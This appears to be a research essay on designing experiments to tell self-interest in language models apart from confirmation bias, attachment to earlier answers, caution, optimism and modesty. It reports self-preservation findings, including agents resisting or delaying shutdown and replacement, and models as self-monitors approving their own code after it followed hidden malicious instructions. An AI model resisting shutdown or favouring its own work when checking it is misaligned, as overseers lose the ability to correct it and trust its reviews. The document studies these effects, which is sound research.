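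Even a label that doesn't name a specific model can shift ratings. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rate one another's choices. The elements had fixed wording, so no model could recognise its own style. The researchers matched selections for quality and labelled each one "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised ratings by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and the true source made no significant difference.

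In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate computer code and other actions for correctness or risk. Changing the stated author of a piece of code (the model itself, another model or no one in particular) typically changed the average rating by less than 0.5 points out of 10. But models often rated code as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve code that had followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. The effect was usually much weaker when another model had written the code.

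The two studies' findings about labels differ less than their conclusions suggest. A shift of 0.4 on a seven-point scale is about 7% of the range, and a shift of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. The tasks also differ, because code can be tested while the quality of story elements is a matter of taste.

An earlier turn may affect a model's judgement for reasons other than self-interest. A model that has just written code has already worked through reasons for writing it that way, and may repeat the same mistake when it checks the code. Confirmation bias would also lead it to defend its earlier choice. In a test of belief updating, a model that first writes an argument for its own system may therefore discount criticism because of what it wrote. The researcher should leave out this step, or require the same argument in every role and in the no-stake condition.

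### Could the model be playing a part?

Because language models learn to follow prompts and adopt characters, a model told that it is the deployed system may argue for that system as a lawyer argues for a client. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies of self-preservation and concludes that role-playing and instruction-following could still explain the results of both.

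The self-preference researchers tried to rule out this explanation for their results. Telling models to be neutral and unbiased barely changed their preferences. Telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" didn't produce the preference for GPT that "You are ChatGPT" did, so the name alone didn't cause the preference. Models also matched words such as "me" with good words when the prompt gave them no identity, but this is weak evidence against role-playing because models may have learned the association from human writing.

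More specific instructions do change behaviour. In the Two-role Benchmark, telling Qwen3-30B-Instruct to put the company's interests above its own lowered its self-preservation rate from 76.6% to 48.3%. An instruction to accept replacement by a superior model lowered the rate to 32.1%, and lowered the Thinking version's rate from 33.2% to 3.2%. Both a model playing a part and a self-interested model that follows instructions would respond this way.

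A better test gives the same stake to something other than the model. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI agents on decisions such as accepting shutdown or handing work to a replacement. The agents resisted or delayed the outcome their user needed in 26% of episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Matched pairs of scenarios kept the decision the same but changed who stood to lose. If agents protected an ordinary tool as often as themselves, a general reluctance to shut down something useful would be the likelier explanation. The study's other results suggest that the agent's own stake matters but isn't the only cause. Restricting the agent instead of deleting it cut the share of episodes in which its resistance blocked the outcome from 24% to 12%. Of the eight changes tested, only this one reduced resistance in which agents cited their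 own fate, while four others reduced resistance in which they cited the task. However, an agent's stated reasons may not be what drives its actions.

For belief updating, a researcher can separate identity from the job the prompt assigns:

| | Job: assess both systems impartially | Job: argue for system A |
|---|---|---|
| The model is system A | Tests for a stake without advocacy | Combines both |
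| The model is unconnected to either system | Neutral baseline | Tests for advocacy without a stake |

If the model favours A only in the right-hand column, it is acting as an advocate. If it also favours A when it is system A but has the role of impartial assessor, advocacy is a less likely explanation. The researcher should repeat the test with A and B swapped, so that differences between the reports cancel as before.

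Training can also give a model a stake in an outcome, without the prompt assigning it a role. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on arguments against being shut down. It reports that training on the version with the most explicit first-person reasons carried over most strongly to new scenarios. But that training directly taught the behaviour the researchers then measured.

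Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, avoided this problem. They trained five open-weight models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's exact weights, its current running process or its whole family of versions. The statements contained no preferences, intentions or value judgments. They then gave the trained models proposals to end one of these things, balancing the order of the options. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models. Those trained to identify with their family rejected its retirement 27 points more often, but accepted every other change more often.

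These results still come from hypothetical choices, and a trained identity may be another role the model plays. But the method lets researchers swap roles without changing the prompt. Suppose a company will either delete a model's current weights and continue the family, or keep the weights and retire the rest of the family. A report that the company is leaning towards deletion is bad news for a model that identifies with its weights and good news for one that identifies with its family. Both models could read an identical report, so differences in role wording could not explain a gap between their updates. Training might also change how each model handles evidence in general, so each would need its own neutral baseline.

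## Which other asymmetries look self-serving?

A language model may respond more to good news about itself because the news agrees with what it already believes, because the news supports an answer it has already given, or because it responds more to good news about anyone. None of these biases requires a stake in the outcome. Researchers can separate them from self-interest by testing a case where these biases and self-interest would lead to different results, such as a model that starts out believing its rival is better. The same biases can also offset real self-interest and hide it.

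### Beliefs and earlier answers

Confirmation bias makes a model respond more to favourable reports about itself only if it already rates itself highly. If it initially rates its rival higher, the same bias makes it respond more to unfavourable reports. A self-serving model responds more to favourable reports in both cases.

When a model has both biases and they add up, testing it from priors on both sides of 50% can separate them. For example, γ_fav might exceed γ_unf by 0.30 when the model starts at 80% but fall short of it by 0.10 when the model starts at 20%. The self-serving bias is the average of +0.30 and −0.10, which is 0.10, and the confirmation bias is half the difference between them, which is 0.20. A researcher who tested only from 80% would attribute the full 0.30 to self-interest.

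A model can also stick with an answer simply because it gave it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested this mainly on Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model. They asked it which of two latitudes was correct for a city and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. A second prompt then presented advice from a fictional model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice supported the first answer, opposed it or was blank. Half the prompts showed the model its first answer, and half replaced it with "xx". Researchers can't hide a first answer from people in this way, because people remember it. The model answered each of 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of advice type, stated accuracy and whether its first answer was shown.

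| | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer, all advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Changed its answer, opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Confidence compared with Bayes' rule, no advice | +0.1 points | +21.0 points |
| Confidence compared with Bayes' rule, supporting advice | +5.1 points | +9.0 points |
| Confidence compared with Bayes' rule, opposing advice | −30.0 points | +8.6 points |

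Seeing its own answer made the model far too confident, even though the answer gave it no new information. The model wasn't just copying what it saw, because in an easy task about even numbers, it changed the answer shown 74.5% of the time when the researchers had substituted a wrong one, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer.

The model's attachment to its first answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to a different model. It then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% of the time when it was hidden. So the attachment depended on whether the answer was presented as the model's own, although the model had nothing to gain from any particular answer about a city's latitude.

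Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model had no confirmation bias, because when its answer was hidden it overreacted to opposing advice but hardly at all to supporting advice. The ratios behind this conclusion, 2.58 and 1.10, compare changes in probability, which exaggerates the difference. For example, an agent might start at 90% confidence, hear from an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and shift its log odds twice as far as it should, whether the advice is supporting or opposing. Supporting advice should raise its confidence to 97.3% but raises it to 99.3%, which is 1.3 times the correct change. Opposing advice should lower it to 69.2% but lowers it to 36.0%, which is 2.6 times the correct change. An agent that overreacts equally to both kinds of advice could therefore produce similar ratios.

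The model's response to advisers who were right only half the time is better evidence of a special sensitivity to opposition, because their advice carried no information. When such an adviser disagreed and the model's initial confidence was about 77%, the model changed its answer around half the time. Some of these changes were random, since the overall figures imply that it changed about one answer in eight with no advice.

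Because of this sensitivity, a model that rates itself above its rival will overreact to criticism and look modest, while one that rates its rival higher will overreact to praise and look self-serving.

Newer models seem less attached to their earlier answers. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models moral dilemmas, then showed each model a position it had not preferred and described it as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o switched to the new position in 91% of trials when told it was its own previous answer, 44% when told it was the user's and 17% when told it was another AI's. Attributing the position to the model rather than to another AI raised the switch rate by 31 to 74 percentage points in the three older models, but by only 5 to 27 points in the five newer ones. The word "your" accounted for most of the effect, so a prompt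 that mentions "your previous estimate" could create an attachment that a neutral phrase would not.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, November 2026) found no such effect in newer models on a different task. Ten models read notes from an unsuccessful search, then searched collections of invented documents. They were about equally likely to try a new approach whether the notes described their own work or a previous assistant's. This is weaker evidence about beliefs, because a model can abandon a search strategy without abandoning an answer.

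The same study shows that an apparent confirmation bias may come from how a model chooses evidence rather than how it weighs it. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. GPT-5.6 Sol's searches found opposing documents 41 points less often after the suggestion. But in the 66 trials where it opened one of these documents, it never adopted the user's wrong answer. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 45% of the trials where it opened opposing evidence. Xiao and Yu note that sycophancy or trust in the user could also explain the suggestion's effect. The models' own hypotheses had smaller and less consistent effects.

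A researcher can separate attachment to an earlier answer from self-interest by showing the model an earlier answer that favours its rival. An attached model will defend that answer, but only if the prompt attributes it to the model. A self-serving model will respond more to evidence in its own favour, whatever the earlier answer was and whoever gave it.

### Caution about harm

A model that responds more strongly to warnings than to reassurance may look self-serving or self-critical, depending on what the warnings are about. A strong response to a report that a rival's software gives patients the wrong dose favours the model, but the same response to a report about its own software works against it.

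The intensive-care study by Zeng and Zhang provides the most detailed evidence of this asymmetry in a model. They changed only the patient's new measurements, keeping the previous measurements and the model's previous assessment the same. The largest changes were 14 breaths a minute in breathing rate, 7 percentage points in blood oxygen saturation and 4 litres a minute in extra oxygen. They tested a worsening and an improving version of each change on 4,545 pairs of consecutive assessments. This part of the study used only Qwen3-8B.

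| Strength of change | Rise in risk after worsening (points) | Fall in risk after improvement (points) | Gap (points) | Gap after dividing by headroom | Approximate steps in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 | 11.7 | 4.8 | −0.03 | 0.66 up, 0.52 down |
| Moderate | 30.9 | 18.7 | 12.1 | +0.06 | 1.29 up, 0.90 down |
| Strong | 45.2 | 25.6 | 19.7 | +0.16 | 2.16 up, 1.37 down |

The log odds in the last column are calculated as if every estimate started at 40%, the value that best fits the other columns. On this scale, worsening evidence appears to have produced the larger step at all three strengths, and the reversal for subtle changes appears to come from the headroom adjustment. This is only a rough check, because the real starting estimates varied between patients.

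The larger response to worsening would be an error only if the matched changes were equally strong evidence, which they probably weren't. Zeng and Zhang matched them in clinical units and kept the results within physiological limits. Oxygen saturation can't exceed 100%, so a patient at 97% can fall by the full 7 points but rise by only 3. Slower breathing is also not always an improvement. Elsewhere in the study, they treat 12 to 20 breaths a minute as normal, so a patient at 16 has no room to improve.

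The results for low-risk patients fit this explanation. For strong changes, the gap after dividing by headroom was 0.32 in the group with the lowest estimated risk, compared with 0.04 to 0.07 in the other three groups. Low-risk patients probably already had nearly normal measurements, so their "improvements" may often have been small.

Even changes of equal size can differ in strength as evidence. Suppose a 7-point fall in oxygen saturation occurs in 12% of patients who later need a ventilator and 2% of those who don't, giving a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of needing one. Suppose also that a 7-point rise occurs in 5% of patients who later need a ventilator and 10% of those who don't, giving a ratio of only 2 in the other direction. A perfect Bayesian would then respond much more to the fall. Researchers could estimate such ratios from hospital records, but the study doesn't report them,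 so we can't tell from it how much of the model's asymmetry was a mistake.

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the model the same warnings and reassurances about different systems. A cautious model will respond more to warnings about dosing errors than to reassurances, whether they concern its own software, a rival's or an unrelated company's. A self-serving model will discount warnings about its own software. Researchers can also replace the dosing errors with something harmless, such as an unattractive screen layout. A self-serving model should still discount criticism of its own software, but caution should no longer have an effect.

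### General optimism

An optimistic model expects good outcomes for everyone, including itself. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure this in 16 models. They wrote 60 scenarios about subjects such as exams, businesses and health, and asked for the probability of success in one prompt and the probability of failure in another. They scored each pair of answers, in percentage points, as follows:

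skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

They interpret a positive score as optimism. By this measure, 14 models were optimistic, with average scores from +4.2 (Gemini Pro 3.1) to +16.6 (GLM-4.7-flash), while Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic.

However, this score can't distinguish optimism from pessimism. It equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two answers leaves it unchanged. A model scores +20 whether it gives success a 70% chance and failure 50%, or the reverse. A model that always gives success 95% and failure 5% scores zero, even though its answers are extremely optimistic. A positive score shows only that the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, as they would if a model overestimated whichever outcome it was asked about.

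The averages for individual models support this reading. GPT-5.4-mini, which scored +13.1, gave success an average probability of 57.3% and failure 55.8%, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as joint inflation rather than optimism about one direction. Sonnet 4.6 gave success 43.4% and failure 48.9%. Averaging each model's success estimate with 100% minus its failure estimate gives about 51% for GPT-5.4-mini and 47% for Sonnet 4.6. These corrected estimates differ by only about 4 points, although the models' published scores differ by 21. Nobody knows the correct probabilities for invented scenarios, so we can't tell even from the corrected figures whether either model was too optimistic.

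The benchmark reveals a wording problem that could affect tests of self-interest. If a researcher always asks how likely the model is to be better than a rival, a tendency to overestimate whichever outcome the question names will favour the model. Asking how likely the rival is to be better in half the questions balances this out.

Another experiment in the paper is closer to belief updating. Adding a sentence of good news to a scenario, such as that a startup's founder had ten years' experience, raised GPT-5.4's and Claude Sonnet's estimates by 13 to 15 points. Adding bad news, such as that the founder had no startup experience, lowered them by only 7 to 10 points. The models had no stake in these people's success, so the larger response to good news could not have been self-serving. It may not have been an error either, because the researchers didn't match the good and bad news for strength.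 Qwen3-8B responded more to bad news than to good news about intensive-care patients.

Expert judgements can provide the standard of accuracy that invented scenarios lack. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compared models' judgements of 327 research proposals with those of experts and described the models as biased towards optimism. A more aggressive prompt generally made the models approve fewer unsound proposals but reject more sound ones. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gave nearly the same results under the standard prompt, so instruction tuning probably didn't cause the optimism.

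A head-to-head comparison is a poor test for general optimism, because one system's success is the other's failure. Predicting whether a system will pass a safety audit is a better test, because any number of systems can pass. An optimistic model will respond more to good news than to bad about every system's audit, while a self-serving model will do so only for its own. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) makes a similar comparison for estimates rather than updates. It compares how likely a model thinks an abstract subject is to face a good or bad situation with how likely it thinks it is to face one itself. The two probabilities may differ for legitimate reasons, since a language model and a person don't face the same risks.

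### Outcomes of the model's own choices

The slot-machine experiments by Schubert and colleagues suggest that making a choice can also change how a model learns. Claude v1.3 learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones, but only when it had chosen the machine. In the experiment that mixed its choices with another player's, its learning rate for its own choices was 0.35 after better-than-expected outcomes and 0.08 after worse ones. A single learning rate was enough to describe how it learned from the other player's results.

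In this comparison, the other player made the choices, and the prompt also stated that winnings from those turns would not count towards the model's total. The asymmetry might have disappeared for either reason. However, the model still learned asymmetrically from the outcomes of the machine it had not chosen, which didn't count towards its total either, and this makes the second explanation less likely.

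There is also a statistical explanation. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, showed that a habit of repeating choices can look like asymmetric learning. Suppose a player keeps choosing the same machine whether it wins or loses. An analysis with no term for habit will estimate a low learning rate for losses because the player didn't switch after losing. Schubert and colleagues fitted models with separate learning rates but no habit term. Habit could also explain why the asymmetry vanished for the other player's turns, since the language model had made no choice on those turns to repeat.

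Later models often repeat the same choice, even after a loss. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model 100 choices between two options that each paid off 25% of the time. With the least random settings, the models switched after a loss only 3% to 9% of the time. In at least 90% of runs, they chose one option at least 80% of the time. The researchers fitted a single learning rate to both good and bad outcomes, so they didn't test whether the asymmetry exists in these models.

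Repetition alone doesn't prove that habit is the cause, because learning more from outcomes that support a choice also leads people to settle on one of two equally good options, as *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* explains. A replication with current models would need separate terms for habit, good outcomes and bad outcomes, and would need to independently vary who chooses and who receives the winnings. *CogBench* measured the difference between the learning rates for good and bad outcomes in 35 models, according to Cho and Koshiyama, but no later study seems to have repeated the condition in which someone else chooses.

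A researcher can test for the same effect in beliefs by having the model recommend one of two systems to a customer in some trials, while in others the customer has already chosen. If making the choice matters, the model will respond more to evidence for the system it recommended, even when it has no connection to either system. If self-interest matters, the model will respond more to evidence for its own system, even when the customer chose that system without its advice.

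### When another bias hides self-interest

Caution about harm can cancel out a self-serving asymmetry. Suppose a model is judging whether its medical software causes dosing errors. With self-interest alone, its responsiveness would be 0.80 to reassuring reports and 0.55 to warnings. If caution adds 0.25 to its responsiveness to warnings, both figures become 0.80 and the model looks even-handed.

A neutral baseline reveals the hidden bias if it uses the same reports about an unrelated company's software. The model's responsiveness there might be 0.70 to reassurance and 0.95 to warnings, a gap of −0.25. Subtracting this from the gap of zero for its own software gives 0.25, the full self-serving asymmetry. A baseline from urns or other harmless subjects would show no gap, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had no self-serving bias.

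Trained modesty is harder to remove. If training has taught a model to play down its abilities, it may accept criticism of itself more readily than praise. A neutral baseline can't correct for this, because the modesty wouldn't appear in questions about an unrelated company. Role swaps can't remove it either, because the modesty may follow the role. Both methods measure self-interest minus modesty, so a result of zero could mean that the two are equally strong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided against its own role in the Two-role Benchmark, which shows that a model can be biased against itself, although those were decisions rather than beliefs.

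No published study seems to have measured how much trained modesty affects belief updating. One way to test for an effect is to give the model a stake unrelated to its merits. For example, a researcher might tell the model that a computer has selected one of two urns, and that the company will keep the model in service if the computer selected urn A and replace it if the computer selected urn B. Modesty gives the model no reason to favour urn B. If the model shows a self-serving asymmetry about the urns but not about its own abilities, modesty may be hiding an asymmetry about its abilities. But the result would not be conclusive, because the model might care more about staying in service than about being better than a rival.

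Comparing a model before and after its training as an assistant could provide further evidence. Cho and Koshiyama made this comparison with their own score, which doesn't measure optimism. Training lowered the score by 6 to 16 points in five Qwen models and raised it by 15 to 41 points in four Llama models. Training can therefore shift a model's probabilities substantially, and in opposite directions for different families, so researchers can't measure the effect of modesty in one family and subtract it from another's results.

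### Predictions that separate the explanations

An experiment can combine favourable and unfavourable priors, harmful and harmless outcomes, and a stake that belongs to the model or to another system, which gives eight conditions. The table starts with the model's own stake, a favourable prior and an unfavourable outcome that would harm people, then changes one factor at a time. "Gap" means γ_fav minus γ_unf. When the stake belongs to another system, a favourable report is one that favours that system.

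Self-interest and modesty are the only explanations in the table that predict a gap when the stake is the model's own and no gap when it is another system's. They predict gaps in opposite directions, so a positive gap that follows this pattern means self-interest outweighs any modesty. To identify attachment, the researcher also has to vary whether the earlier answer or choice was the model's own.

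| Explanation | Gap at the start | Prior becomes unfavourable | Outcome becomes harmless | Stake becomes another system's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Positive | Positive | Positive | None |
| Confirmation bias | Positive | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| Overreaction to opposing evidence | Negative | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| Attachment to an earlier favourable answer or choice | Positive | Positive, unless the earlier answer or choice changes too | Positive | Positive, if the model gave the answer or made the choice |
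| Caution about harm | Negative | Negative | None | Negative |
| General optimism | Positive | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Trained modesty | Negative | Negative | Negative | None |

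## Does a baseline from neutral topics hold for questions about the model itself?

A baseline from a single neutral topic is unreliable for questions about the model itself, because a language model's ordinary errors vary with the subject, the kind of question and the source of the evidence. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about other AI systems, measuring how much the baseline varies across many neutral topics, or changing the model's stake in the answer while keeping the question the same.

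Subtracting a baseline depends on a transfer assumption: without a stake, the model would show the same gap between γ_fav and γ_unf on the self-related question as on the neutral one. If that is false, the subtraction gives

difference in gaps = effect of the stake + (generic gap on self-related questions − generic gap on neutral questions)

Suppose the gap is 0.25 on questions about the model and 0.05 on questions about two bridge designs. Subtracting the bridge baseline leaves 0.20. But if questions about AI would produce a gap of 0.15 even if the model had no stake in the answer, only 0.10 comes from the stake.

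Only the gap has to be the same for neutral topics and questions about the model. The researcher can estimate δ and the average level of γ from the self-related trials, so these can differ between topics without causing a false result.

### Why questions about AI may be different

Models may have already learned answers to some questions about AI. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), AI systems consistently put the risk at about 10%, although people disagree widely. Their training data may have included published answers. A learned answer might change less in response to new evidence than an estimate the model makes on the spot, though the study did not test this.

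Questions about AI can also be vaguer than a question about which urn a ball came from, because "better than a rival" could mean many things. In *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, Drobner and Goerg (2024) make a similar criticism of experiments on people, which often compare beliefs about oneself with beliefs about something else. The two subjects may differ in how ambiguous they are and how high people's prior beliefs are, as well as in how much people care about them.

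Trust in sources may also differ between topics. Li and colleagues consider an observer who thinks a source is right with probability r and otherwise uninformative. If the source states a probability s, the observer should answer r × s + (1 − r)/2. If a report gives 80%, the observer should answer 80% with full trust, but 65% if r is 0.5. A model may have learned from its training text that AI developers exaggerate their test results. It would then respond weakly to good results for any AI system, and a baseline from bridge designs would make this reasonable doubt look like the model's bias against itself.

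A baseline from written reports may not apply to a model that learns about itself from its own successes and failures. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *LADDER* that models can accurately report performance figures they are given but struggle to judge their own abilities from noisy feedback during a task.

### The same news, opposite errors

Research on people explains how ordinary errors can change so much between tasks. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that the strength of a signal depends on several features of the situation, and that people pay only limited attention to each. For a feature they partly ignore, they rely on a default value from past experience:

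perceived value = α × true value + (1 − α) × default value

Here α is the attention a person pays to the feature, from 0 to 1.

An earlier version of the work, *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (2025), includes an experiment in which participants saw a firm's profits. Some judged whether the firm was good or bad, and others forecast its future profits. The researchers varied the size of the latest shock to profits and its persistence, ρ, the share of a shock that carries over to the next month.

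Persistence has opposite effects in the two tasks. It makes a shock more informative about next month's profits but less informative about the firm's quality, because persistent profits depend more on last month's profits and less on how good the firm is. With a shock of ε standard deviations, the correct changes are:

- **Judging the firm:** log likelihood ratio = (1 − ρ) × ε + (1 − ρ)²/2
- **Forecasting next month:** change in forecast = ρ × ε

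The first formula applies when the average profits of good and bad firms are one standard deviation apart. The second leaves out what the shock reveals about the firm's quality.

People judging the firm ignored persistence completely (an α of 0) and acted as if it were always 0.6. Forecasters had an α of 0.4 and a default of 0.9. For a medium shock of 0.8 standard deviations, these fitted values imply the following responsiveness, where 1 is correct:

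| True persistence | Judging the firm | Forecasting next month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

When persistence is 0.1, the same news produces about a third of the correct update in one task and nearly six times the correct update in the other. In *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2026) also found that people underreact to signals when judging an underlying state but overreact to the same signals when forecasting. They attribute this mainly to people using different simplifying rules in the two tasks. Under either explanation, a baseline from forecasts would be badly wrong for judgements.

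Small changes to a survey can also change the errors people make. When Bastianello and Imas asked extra questions about persistence, participants became more sensitive to persistence and less sensitive to the size of the shock. A question about average long-run profits produced a default persistence of 0.1 in the survey about judging firms and 0.9 in the survey about forecasting.

If models have similar limits, equally strong reports can produce a generic gap. Winning five tests out of five is as informative as winning 19 out of 33 in the earlier coin example. A model might consider the number of tests when reading about drug trials but ignore it when reading about AI systems. A baseline from drug trials would show no gap, and the researcher would attribute the whole gap on AI questions to self-interest. Swapping the names in a single report avoids this problem.

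Correcting for signal strength with a curve fitted to another topic is also risky. At a persistence of 0.9, each extra standard deviation of shock should add 0.1 to the log odds that the firm is good. The fitted values imply that people add 0.2, so they overreact more as the signal gets stronger, which reverses the usual pattern. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* gives a more general reason to avoid urns as a baseline for AI questions. It predicts underreaction in simple settings with precise signals and overreaction in complex settings with noisy ones, and its experiments support both predictions.

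### How stable are a model's errors?

Kawada and Kellis (2026) provide the most extensive evidence on language models in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. They ran more than ten million trials on 12 open-weight models in eight domains. They measured how strongly a model favoured each possible answer to a problem, such as 4 × 28 + 15, then showed it an answer from a user or a software tool. Their prior weight, which corresponds to δ, is the share of the model's original log odds between two answers that remains after it sees this answer.

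All the measured prior weights were below 1. Across 51 combinations of model and domain, covering word problems, logic and physics, the weight ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. Most of the variation came from the pairing of model and domain, so a model with a high weight in one domain could have a low one in another. When a user supplied the answer, Llama-3.1-8B had a weight of 0.51 in arithmetic but only 0.05 when working out family members' genes.

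In arithmetic, all nine models tested also gave their original view less weight when the new answer came from a tool than when it came from a user, with differences of 0.11 to 0.60. Llama-3.1-8B did the reverse in the genetics problems, giving its original view a weight of 0.20 with tools and 0.05 with users. The main error, too little weight on the original view, therefore had the same direction in both domains, though its size differed.

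These results are a reason for caution about δ, but they do not directly test the transfer assumption, because the answers were neither good nor bad news for the models. No published study seems to have measured the gap between γ_fav and γ_unf in one model across many neutral topics.

Errors can change even within one kind of task. Bini and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were nearly correct when forecasting one period ahead but showed human-like biases at longer horizons. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B overreacted steadily less across six levels of persistence, as people do.

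A baseline from neutral topics may hold better for the general size of updates than for judgements about particular pieces of evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* reports that when a model trained on two fields of biology was tested on a third, its calibration carried over but its ability to tell which hypotheses were more likely did not. Biases tied to particular details may not carry over at all. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) took three biases that had each appeared in only one of three tasks (hiring, lending and university admissions) and tested them in the other two. Two of the three, concerning formal writing and fluency in Spanish, were probably specific to the original task or model.

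### Asking about another AI system

A baseline built from the same questions about other AI systems keeps the vocabulary, the vagueness and much of the relevant training text the same. The neutral arbiter in the Two-role Benchmark provides this kind of baseline for decisions, and the role-swap trials in which the model is neither system provide one for beliefs.

Some evidence suggests that models treat information about themselves much like information about other models. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models received a record of their own past behaviour and predicted how they would behave on new tests. Their predictions correlated at 0.19 with their actual behaviour, while those of a separate model given the same records correlated at 0.28. The models also did no better with their own records than with another model's. This makes other AI systems a more plausible baseline, although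 similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar responses to good and bad news.

The comparison should use two unconnected systems, not just the model's rival, because a model may have a stake in a rival doing badly. Chae and colleagues also found that labeling work as another model's can bias ratings, as can labeling it as the model's own. The evidence about each system must be the same. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that comparing a model's ratings of its own work with its ratings of other models' work can falsely suggest self-bias if the other work is worse. Invented systems with identical test results avoid this problem.

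Like any neutral baseline, this one still misses trained modesty about the model's own abilities.

### Using the spread of neutral topics

A researcher can measure the gap on many neutral topics, rather than just one, and check whether the self-related gap is unusual. Suppose eight topics, such as bridge designs, crop varieties and delivery firms, give gaps of −0.10, −0.06, −0.03, 0.00, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.12. A self-related gap of 0.09 is not unusual, because one neutral topic produced a larger gap, but a self-related gap of 0.30 is well outside the range.

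A gap of 0.15 is harder to judge. It is larger than all eight neutral gaps, but a ninth neutral topic would have a one in nine chance of producing the largest gap just by luck. Getting that chance down to one in 20 would take 19 neutral topics. Alternatively, the researcher can assume that gaps follow a bell curve and calculate a 95% range for a new topic:

mean ± t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/number of topics)

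The eight gaps have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.073. With t = 2.36 for eight topics, the range is −0.17 to 0.19, which includes 0.15 but not 0.30.

The choice of topics can decide the result. Adding a ninth topic with a gap of −0.40 would widen the range to between −0.41 and 0.34, and even a gap of 0.30 would no longer stand out. Such a topic is plausible, since Zeng and Zhang found a large asymmetry in clinical judgements where the model had no stake. Leaving out every topic like this would make the range too narrow, but including topics unlike the self-related question could hide a real bias. The researcher should choose the topics before seeing any results and use the same report template for all of them, so that "favourable" refers to the same position in the text each time.

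If features such as vagueness or familiarity affect the gap, the researcher can get a better baseline by predicting the gap from those features. The researcher fits a regression to all but one of the neutral topics, predicts the gap for the one left out, and repeats this for each topic. The error on the self-related topic can then be compared with these errors. If the regression usually misses a held-out neutral topic by 0.05, missing the self-related topic by 0.20 is notable. This works only if some of the neutral topics are as vague and familiar as questions about the model.

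A baseline also needs to include enough kinds of error. In a laboratory experiment on people, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024, *Belief Bias Identification*) found that biases based on preferences looked less common after accounting for additional distortions.

### Changing the stake but not the question

Drobner and Goerg varied how much people cared about a single topic, so they didn't have to compare different topics. Their 419 participants took a 15-question IQ test and estimated their chance of scoring in the top half of their session. Each person then read one of two articles, which presented evidence either that IQ tests predict income and health or that they are a poor measure of intelligence. The article couldn't affect participants' priors because they had already given their first estimate.

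They then received two signals about whether they were in the top half. A randomly chosen messenger delivered each signal, and two of the three possible messengers always told the truth while the third always lied. Each signal was therefore right two-thirds of the time, with a likelihood ratio of 2. Drobner and Goerg estimated the same equation as Mobius and colleagues:

| | Article supporting IQ tests | Article criticising IQ tests |
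|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| γ for good news | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| γ for bad news | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Gap | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The two gaps differ by 0.30 (p = 0.025). People who read the supportive article were also more likely to update in the wrong direction after bad news than after good news, while those who read the critical article were not. Since both groups had the same question and signals, this is much better evidence of a motive than a comparison between different topics. The true effect could be larger, because people who read the critical article may still have cared about their scores.

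We can't tell from the estimates whether the motive changed people's responsiveness or made them lean towards a flattering answer. The supportive article raised γ for good news by 0.15 and lowered γ for bad news by 0.14. A constant lean of 0.10 in log odds after every signal would have almost the same effect. Drobner and Goerg argue against a uniform shift because the supportive article raised final estimates by 8.1 points among people with two good signals, but by only 0.6 points among those with mixed signals and 3.7 among those with two bad ones. However, their fitted responsiveness values would predict an increase of roughly 4 to 5 points in all three groups, and the estimates are too uncertain to rule that out. Varying the accuracy of the signals would separate the two explanations.

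Other stakes can vary in the same way, as money did in Barron's equal-stakes treatment. In *Motivated beliefs and anticipation of uncertainty resolution*, people updated optimistically when they expected never to learn the truth but neutrally when they expected to learn it immediately.

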